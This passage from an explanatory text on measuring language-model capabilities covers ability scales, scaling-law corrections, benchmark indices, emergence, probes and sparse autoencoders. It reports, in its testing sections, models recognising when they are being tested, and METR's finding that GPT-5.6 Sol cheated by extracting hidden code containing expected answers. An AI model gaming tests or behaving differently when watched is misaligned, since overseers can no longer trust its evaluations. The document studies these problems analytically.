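Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models, of which o1 did best. For each level on a scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and worked out how often the model succeeded. They fitted a logistic curve to these success rates. A simple curve of this kind is

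P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where P is the chance of success and a sets how steeply it falls as questions get harder. When difficulty equals ability, P is 50%, and this is how Zhou and colleagues define ability. For a model with an ability of 3, a question of difficulty 4 and a = 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e), or 27%. At difficulty 2, the same model has a 73% chance. If a is 3, its chance at difficulty 4 drops to about 5%. The curves for attention turned out to be steep, so knowing a model's ability there says a lot about which questions it will fail. Those for knowledge of social science were much flatter.

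An ability measured like this doesn't depend on how many hard questions a benchmark includes. In the 2025 preprint, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and gets 62% of the relevant questions right. If someone filled the test with copies of its hardest questions, the score would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and so the ability, would stay the same.

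The scales also help to explain results that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized model, scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical problems, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those three scales, while one from OlymMATH Hard requires around 4 and sometimes 5. The model does slightly worse on another benchmark, GPQA, than on OlymMATH Easy because GPQA, though easier in reasoning, also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

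Such mixtures are common. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of 20 benchmarks covers a wide range of the demands it claims to measure and makes few demands of other kinds. None met both conditions. The Civil Service Examination set claims to measure logical reasoning, but by their criteria it is sensitive to knowledge of applied and social science instead.

They trained a small statistical model for each language model to predict its results on single questions, using only the 19 ratings. They compared it with two methods that used the question's text: a fine-tuned Llama model, and a simpler method that represents the question by the average of its words. The figures below are averages over the 15 language models. Each is the chance that a question the language model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

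| Forecast from | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average of words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings have no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they gain one that grows as the questions become less familiar. On unseen benchmarks, forecasts based on the ratings differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average. Still, a score of 0.75 leaves many individual failures unpredicted, and the score for o1 was only 0.71.

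Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, gives a more impressive number, about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed. But accuracy is a different measure. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so predicting success every time would be 71% accurate without distinguishing between questions.

Zhou and colleagues regard the abilities they measure as causal explanations of a model's successes and failures. That seems too strong, because they infer a model's ability from the questions it passed and failed. Saying that it failed because its ability was too low therefore partly repeats the observation. The explanation does add something, since the same ratings help to forecast results on benchmarks that weren't used in the fitting. But it leaves out the steps between question and answer, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation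 to include. The collection also contains few good questions at level 5 or above, so the scales are least informative about the strongest models.

### Inputs that nobody tried

A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row, which is below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n. So 3,000 passes in a row are good evidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand times, provided the tests are a random sample of the inputs it will receive. If they aren't, running more tests hardly helps. For example, the exclusive-or networks A and B differ everywhere inside the square, but testing them at a thousand points along its edges would not tell them apart.

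Tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, show how a claim about capability can change when the inputs change. In the standard test, one person puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another person moves it. A child who understands beliefs will expect the first person to look where they left it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how language models did when researchers gave them tests of this kind.

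GPT-4 did as well as people on a collection of published tests. Critics replied that these tests had probably been in its training data. In another study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tests, and GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. Because these tests were new, pure memorisation was a less likely explanation for the result.

Ullman then made small changes to tests that GPT-3.5 could pass. In one test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is transparent, the person can see the popcorn and has no reason to believe the label, but GPT-3.5 often failed to account for such changes. Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors disappeared when the text spelled out what followed from the change, for example that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. At least some of the failures therefore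 came from ignorance of how everyday objects work, which makes them weaker evidence that GPT-3.5 had learned only the form of the puzzle and nothing about beliefs.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and newer ones may pass all of these tests. But no single result would have justified a firm claim about whether a model could reason about beliefs. A model could have achieved the original score through memorisation, and could have failed the changed tests because of a gap in knowledge that had little to do with other minds.

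### Tests that a model recognises

The calculation with 3,000 passes also assumes that the model responds to tests as it does to other inputs, which might not hold if it can tell them apart. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, reported that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

The rise makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere, though it does not show that the model behaved better when it noticed a test or that it was trying to deceive anyone. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would share the features that let the model recognise them as tests. For a similar reason, Barez and colleagues consider behavioural safety measures unreliable when a model might have a hidden objective.

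Testers can try to make their tests look more like ordinary use, or they can compare cases in which the model seems to detect the test with cases in which it doesn't. The comparison depends on sorting the cases correctly. If testers sort them by whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test, they will miss any case in which the model detects the test but writes nothing about it.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

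Many current models write out steps before they answer. These steps are output like the rest of the model's text, so they are often useful as behavioural evidence, but they are not a record of the computation. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which language models had to choose between gambles. The models chose almost perfectly when they reasoned in writing first. When they did not, their choices were erratic and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all.

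Written reasoning can improve an answer but may still be a poor account of how the model reached it, just as network C's formula can give the right outputs for A without describing A's steps.

Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 using the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", which suggests that a model can do a lot without a written explanation. At that setting, there was presumably very little private reasoning to read for clues about how it solved the games. At the other settings, the harness preserved Astra's reasoning, but ARC Prize could not see it.

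The notes that Astra kept on the Standard harness are more informative. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn number, the player's position, whether it was carrying anything, and the direction it faced. Since the harness passed these notes on to later turns, they could affect what Astra did next, whereas an explanation written after the last move could not. A tester without access to Astra's weights or activations could check whether they did by changing the position in a note and seeing whether the next move changed with it.

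### How far better tests can go

Defenders of behavioural testing can fairly blame many of these problems on bad tests. A model is less likely to have memorised the answers to new questions. Comparing pairs of equally hard tasks can isolate the effect of a single factor, and rating what each question demands can show that a "reasoning" benchmark partly tests knowledge. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses and label the conditions clearly.

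A good test can also show that its makers were wrong, without anyone looking inside the model. ARC Prize had expected models to need more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Better test design cannot supply a list of all the inputs that matter. Choosing points at random from the whole square would soon distinguish A from B, but this works because the square has known edges. Nobody can draw a random sample of the requests that people will make of a language model next year. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it notes that its own tests use games with fixed rules and definite goals. A near-perfect score on these games does not show what Astra would do if the rules changed halfway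 through, or if nobody had settled what counts as winning.

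## Trends in capability across many models

Tests measure how an existing model performs on chosen inputs. People also want to know about models that don't exist yet, such as whether one with ten times as many weights would be worth the cost. To find out, researchers look for regularities in how scores across many trained models change with size, training data or release date. They don't need to look inside the models to do this.

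### A formula for the loss

A language model's *loss* on a text is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula:

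L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because human text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to measured losses.

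Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. Their constants, before rounding, were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392, or 0.085, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849, or 0.142. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.92, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 15% (e^−1.92) for the correct token.

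These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. The original paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The new fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

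| For Chinchilla | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Reduction from doubling N | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Reduction from doubling D | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The two predicted losses are close, but the published and corrected constants imply different ratios of data to weights. Doubling the weights takes as much computation as doubling the data. With the published constants, doubling the data clearly lowers the loss more, and the best ratio would be about 70 tokens per weight. With the corrected constants, both lower the loss about equally, so Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight was about right. Hoffmann and colleagues had also obtained roughly 20 by two other methods.

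Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per weight has held up fairly well for models of the same kind. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio stays near 20 under three interpretations of the original models' weight counts. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to models that generate text by a different procedure, and recommended 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's rule.

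The 2020 scaling law implied that developers should spend most of any extra computation on making models larger. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces its disagreement with the Chinchilla law mainly to the 2020 study's use of small models and a parameter count that left out the weights that turn tokens into numbers. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also points to details of the training schedule. Researchers still use the Chinchilla formula, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants, but the values of those constants depend on how researchers train the models and what they count.

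### A few numbers behind many benchmarks

The loss is a poor guide to whether a model can write a working program. Researchers could fit a similar law to a programming benchmark, but they would need a series of models of different sizes, which few can afford to train. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses models that other people had already published. It collects scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes made by much the same recipe.

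They analysed the scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component is roughly an average of all eight scores and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%.

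Within a family, the first component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Ruan and colleagues therefore split the relationship between computation and performance into two steps:

capability = a × log(computation) + b

log-odds of an error on a new task = c × capability + d

The constants a and b differ between families, because some training recipes get more capability out of the same computation. For any one task, c and d are the same for every family, so models from all the families can help estimate them. The full version uses several capabilities at once. Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict accurately how GPT-4 would do on tests that require a model to act over many steps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that such laws predict better than ones based on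 computation or size alone.

Later studies use far more benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. In blocks of the data with no missing scores, two factors accounted for over 90% of the variation. They hid some known scores and estimated them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. They also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release and five of its own scores, with a median error of 4.8 points. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach with hundreds of models and adds a margin of error to each prediction.

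Language models may have more than two or three abilities. Ruan and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included in the analysis. A sample that ranges from very weak to very strong models will tend to have a large first component, because the strong models do better at nearly everything. The analysis can't detect an ability that no benchmark tests, or one at which every model is equally bad.

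### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks together

Old and new models are hard to compare on a single benchmark. Most older models would score near zero on one that separates this year's best models, and the newest models get almost everything right on old benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts old and new models on one scale by using models that were tested on more than one benchmark. If models X and Y were tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, Y's two scores make it possible to compare X with Z.

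Epoch AI's *Methodology* models a system's expected score on a whole benchmark with the same logistic curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted to single abilities. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability score of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

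A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark scores alone. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The scores do not determine the scale, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a 20-point gap is as large as the gap between those two models. These values do not imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

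*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the index, with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot capture what a model can do, and their data contain examples. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* now recalculates a model's index from benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics.

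Ho and colleagues also found that the best models had improved at a steady rate, each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended this trend to 2028, but warned that the method doesn't account for what drives it or what might slow it.

### Choices that change the trend

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in that human time, at which it succeeds half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

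In January, METR (2026) published updated horizons and how fast those of the best models had doubled. The rate depends on where the trend line starts. The last column of the table below extends each line by one year from 320 minutes, METR's estimate at the time of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon.

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 320 minutes, one year on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
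| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The pattern suggests that progress sped up, but starting later leaves fewer models for estimating the rate, and the newest estimates are the least certain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more, only five had a measured human time, and the rest had estimated times.

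In June, estimates of a single model's horizon varied even more widely. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remained for the long tasks.

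Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That judgement is reasonable, but because it already relies on the trend, it isn't fresh evidence that the trend has continued.

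### Are sudden jumps real?

Some abilities seem to appear all at once. Small models do no better than chance on a task, but models above a certain size do much better. Wei and colleagues called these abilities *emergent* in 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump may come from how researchers score the answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

The way a test is scored can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, will answer correctly 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token, that rises to 2.8%, at 90% to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's size,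 while the verdict changes from "fail" to "pass" at a single point.

This explains many jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training and scored them on multiple-choice exams. Both accuracy and the probability of the correct choice, a continuous measure, began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

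Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested whether the jumps depend partly on chance. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models doing well and the others failing almost completely. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on the seeds. The two clusters remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss.

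Models with fewer than three layers never learned to add longer numbers, so there was also a real minimum size. Because this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, a graph with one model per size would put it in the wrong place.

To repeat this on larger models, they reset the last layers of a language model with 80 different seeds and continued the training. They again found two clusters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The clusters differed largely in answer format, since the failing models had not learned to give a valid choice at all. Resetting a few layers is also a substitute for training from scratch 80 times, which would take much more compute.

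Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten complete training runs for each of five model sizes, the largest with only 410 million weights. On a task that required repeating a pattern, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. In each successful run, the probability of the right token rose abruptly. The timing of this rise varied with the random seed, and it came earlier on average in larger models.

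The dispute no longer has two clear sides. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others. An individual model can acquire an ability suddenly while the average over many models rises smoothly. If 30% of training runs reach a score of 90% and the rest score 0, the average is 27%, but no model scores near that. A company that can afford only one very large training run gets a model that scores either 90% or 0.

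### A hundred models are not a hundred observations

Having more data points usually makes statistical estimates more confident, but this requires the points to be independent, which published models are not. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Cartography* that, of the more than 4,000 public leaderboard entries they studied, many are modified copies of a few original models, made by training them a little further, merging them with others or storing their weights less precisely. Treating every entry as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

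If n models come in families of m, and deviations from the trend correlate at ρ within a family, then by a standard formula the models carry about as much information about the average as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 100 models in families of ten with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 12 independent models (100/8.2).

Models' outputs show their ancestry. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapted biologists' methods for drawing family trees and applied them to text from 111 open and 45 closed models. The trees reproduced known relationships well, and a model's distance from others helped to predict its benchmark scores.

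Models from different companies also behave alike in many ways, because most are transformers trained on large parts of the same Internet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models generally agreed more often in their wrong answers.

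Some of the evidence that different models are similar is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. But it measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so the shared outcome alone can produce a high correlation. For example, two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned from entirely different sources.

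Analysts can allow for some of this dependence. Ruan and colleagues gave each model family its own constants, and Hardy and colleagues estimated how much the effect of size varies with a model's origin and other circumstances. That variation was almost as large as the average effect for ordinary benchmark scores, but the effect was much more stable for a general ability estimated from all the benchmarks together. These corrections work only for relationships analysts know about, and companies rarely publish their training data.

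### From the average to the single case

Scaling laws and leaderboard trends support different kinds of forecast. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the size and data for each training run, so their formula can predict the effect of doubling either one while keeping the rest of the recipe the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) warns that leaderboard trends, by contrast, mix the effects of size with those of new training recipes and efforts to do well on particular benchmarks, so they should not be read as controlled laws.

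Neither kind explains how a model does a task. The size term in the formula gets smaller as N grows, but it doesn't describe what the extra weights do. Researchers can estimate α without knowing any of the circuits in their models.

Forecasts for individual models are also less exact than they appear from the headline figures. A median error of 4.6 points means that half the estimates miss by more than that. Even a perfect forecast of a score of 80% would not show which fifth of the questions the model will get wrong. The loss is also an average, taken over every token in a large body of text. Two models could both have a loss of 1.97 even if one predicts French well and computer code badly and the other does the reverse, and nobody could tell from the formula which would be the better translator.

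## Readings of internal activity

Two models with the same loss may be good at different things, and someone with access to both could look for the difference in their activations. Activations are easy to record, but they are unlabelled numbers, and researchers have to work out which properties of the text, if any, the numbers encode.

### The inputs that excite a neuron

The simplest method is to collect the inputs that most activate a single neuron. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus developed ways to see what the parts of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, responded to. Its early layers detected edges, and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Karpathy and others then inspected language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of the current line. As Barez and colleagues note, nobody had trained the networks to have such neurons.

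A list of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on each of twenty photographs of dogs and 3 on each of five thousand photographs of carpets. The twenty strongest examples are all dogs, but carpets account for almost 99% of the neuron's total activity. A description of the neuron is therefore more convincing if it also predicts activation on inputs other than those used to write it.

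In 2023, a team at OpenAI automated this test for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation for each token of other texts. The team scored each explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations, and few explanations scored well.

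A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google made in 2014. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

### Probes

If no single neuron tracks a property, the activations of many neurons together still might. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a property of the network's input. The simplest kind computes

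p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

where a is the list of activations, w · a is their weighted sum, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. To build a probe for past tense, a researcher labels some sentences as past or present, records the activations for each, and fits w and b to the labels. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tries the probe on new sentences.

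According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probing between 2016 and 2019 to find many kinds of information in networks' activations, including parts of speech and sentence length. Dalvi and colleagues also used a probe's weights to find the individual neurons that contributed most to its prediction.

A probe on the hidden activations of exclusive-or network B could easily be used to identify which of the two inputs was the 1, but no probe could do this for network A. In a large network, a probe's failure is less conclusive, because the property being probed for may be present in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

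A probe's success is also ambiguous. A weighted sum of the raw inputs cannot separate the cases where exclusive or is 1 from those where it is 0, but a weighted sum of A's hidden activations can, so the hidden layer must have done part of the computation. A probe with its own hidden layer could separate the cases from the raw inputs, so its accuracy would show that the probe had learned exclusive or without showing anything about the network.

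Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same in every sentence, and trained a probe to predict those labels. The network never learned these labels, so a probe that does well on this *control task* has mostly memorised which label goes with each word. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For example, if a simple probe scores 96% on parts of speech and 70% on the control task, its selectivity is 26 points. If a more complex probe scores 97% and 93%, its selectivity is 4 points, so its slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence that the network encodes parts of speech.

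Control tasks don't catch every mistake. If most of the false sentences in a training set contain the word "not", a probe for falsehood may detect negation instead, and researchers would need to test it on true sentences containing "not" to find out. If a probe does detect the right property, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test this by removing the information and checking whether the output changes.

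### More features than neurons

The *superposition* hypothesis is that neurons like 4e:55 arise because a layer encodes more features than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two activations, which can be negative, and needs to encode three features. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

- car: (1, 0)
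- cat: (−0.5, 0.87)
- flower: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and applies the rectifier. For a picture of a car, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for "car" is 1, and the readings for "cat" and "flower" are −0.5, which the rectifier turns into 0. The layer therefore reads each feature without error when it occurs alone.

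If the picture shows a car and a cat, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readings for both are 0.5, half their proper strength. If it shows all three things, the directions cancel out, so the activations are (0, 0) and no information is left.

So the arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, about 99% of the pictures with any of the features have just one. Adding more features makes confusion more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that encode five concepts as the corners of a pentagon, in which a network might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". Directions can overlap much less in large layers. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by less than 2%, compared with 50% in the example with three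 features.

Someone who studied only the first activation in that example would see it rise for cars and fall for both cats and flowers, with no obvious reason for the grouping. If superposition is common, single neurons are often the wrong thing to study, and researchers need to find the directions first.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that looks for these directions without any labels. It takes the first network's activations x, converts them into a longer list of feature strengths f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

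f = r(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here r is the rectifier, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one candidate feature. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that favours explanations with few active features. Researchers choose m, the number of candidate features, and λ, the size of the penalty. They also keep the columns of W₂ at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

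In the example with three features, an autoencoder that has found the "cat" direction can rebuild a cat's activations using one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. One that used the two axes instead would need two features, at strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the total loss is lower with the true directions.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. They extracted many interpretable features, although the median neuron in the same model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. By mid-2024, researchers were using the method on models with billions of weights.

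But the objective doesn't always favour the features that people want. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are directions at right angles, and the network uses both when it encodes a dog. Reconstructing that encoding from the two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature halfway between them can reconstruct it at a strength of √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training may therefore produce a "dog" feature that includes the animal part, together with an "animal" feature that is inactive for dogs. Using the second feature to find texts about animals would miss those about dogs. Barez and colleagues discuss this problem, known as absorption, along with duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed.

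The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a feature has strength 1 and the autoencoder rebuilds it at strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder would assign the feature a strength of 0.9.

### The same scores from random networks

Interpretable features may not be evidence of what a network has learned. One team trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the usual summary measures, including how well a language model could explain the features, the results were much like those from trained transformers.

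One possible reason is that text has plenty of structure before any network processes it. The word "Paris" enters a transformer as its own list of numbers. Random layers scramble the list the same way each time, so a direction may still separate "Paris" from most other words. An autoencoder can find this direction, and a language model can correctly explain that the feature responds to "Paris".

Some features of trained models clearly did come from learned computation, but researchers couldn't tell how many from the average scores. If features from a trained model scored 80% and features from a copy with random weights scored 78%, the 80% would be almost no evidence that training had produced the features. Researchers therefore need a random network for comparison, much as they need a control task for a probe.

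### Turning activations into words

Some methods translate a language model's activations directly into words, without first searching for features. The *logit lens* takes the model's final step, which scores each token in the vocabulary, and applies it to the residual stream partway through the model. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and "Paris" has the highest score after 20 of 32 layers, the model has probably retrieved the answer by then.

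The logit lens often gives nonsense for early layers, whose activations may encode information in a form that the final step can't decode. The *tuned lens* gives clearer readings by adding a small trained translation for each layer, but, as with a probe, some of the information may come from the translation. Another variant, the *Jacobian lens*, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function would change if each input changed slightly. Barez and colleagues describe this lens as a way of decoding "computational dispositions".

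Other methods produce whole sentences. With *Patchscopes*, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into a second run, and uses the second run's prompt to ask for a description of whatever is in that position. *LatentQA* fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations, such as "Is the user a doctor?"

When one model is used to describe another's activations in words, its answers are easy to read but hard to check, because the describing model has its own knowledge of the world and may guess. If an activation comes from the word "Eiffel", the answer "a tower in Paris" might reflect what the model being studied had encoded at that point, or the describing model might have recognised the word and added the rest. A useful control is to ask the same question about an activation from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it didn't come from the activation.

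In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues examined which representations are *verbalizable*, meaning that a model can put their content into words. This matters for all the methods in this group because they can only return words. If a network uses some of the "alien concepts" that Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about, a lens will still print the nearest tokens, and the reader won't be able to tell from the output that they fit poorly.

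### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that much of this machinery may be unnecessary. He had helped write the 2020 paper that made neuron 4e:55 famous and had started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons. He now says that he and his colleagues misread the main evidence for superposition.

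He looked again at the pictures that excite 4e:55 and saw that they had a V shape in common. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. This description also covers inputs that "cats and cars" does not. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to the face of a dobermann, so an animal's face alone isn't enough to excite it.

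A 30 October revision of the essay made the claim more precise. The neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

The 2020 paper also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons in the next layer, apparently to save space. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, although one would have to if the network were storing the car there. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

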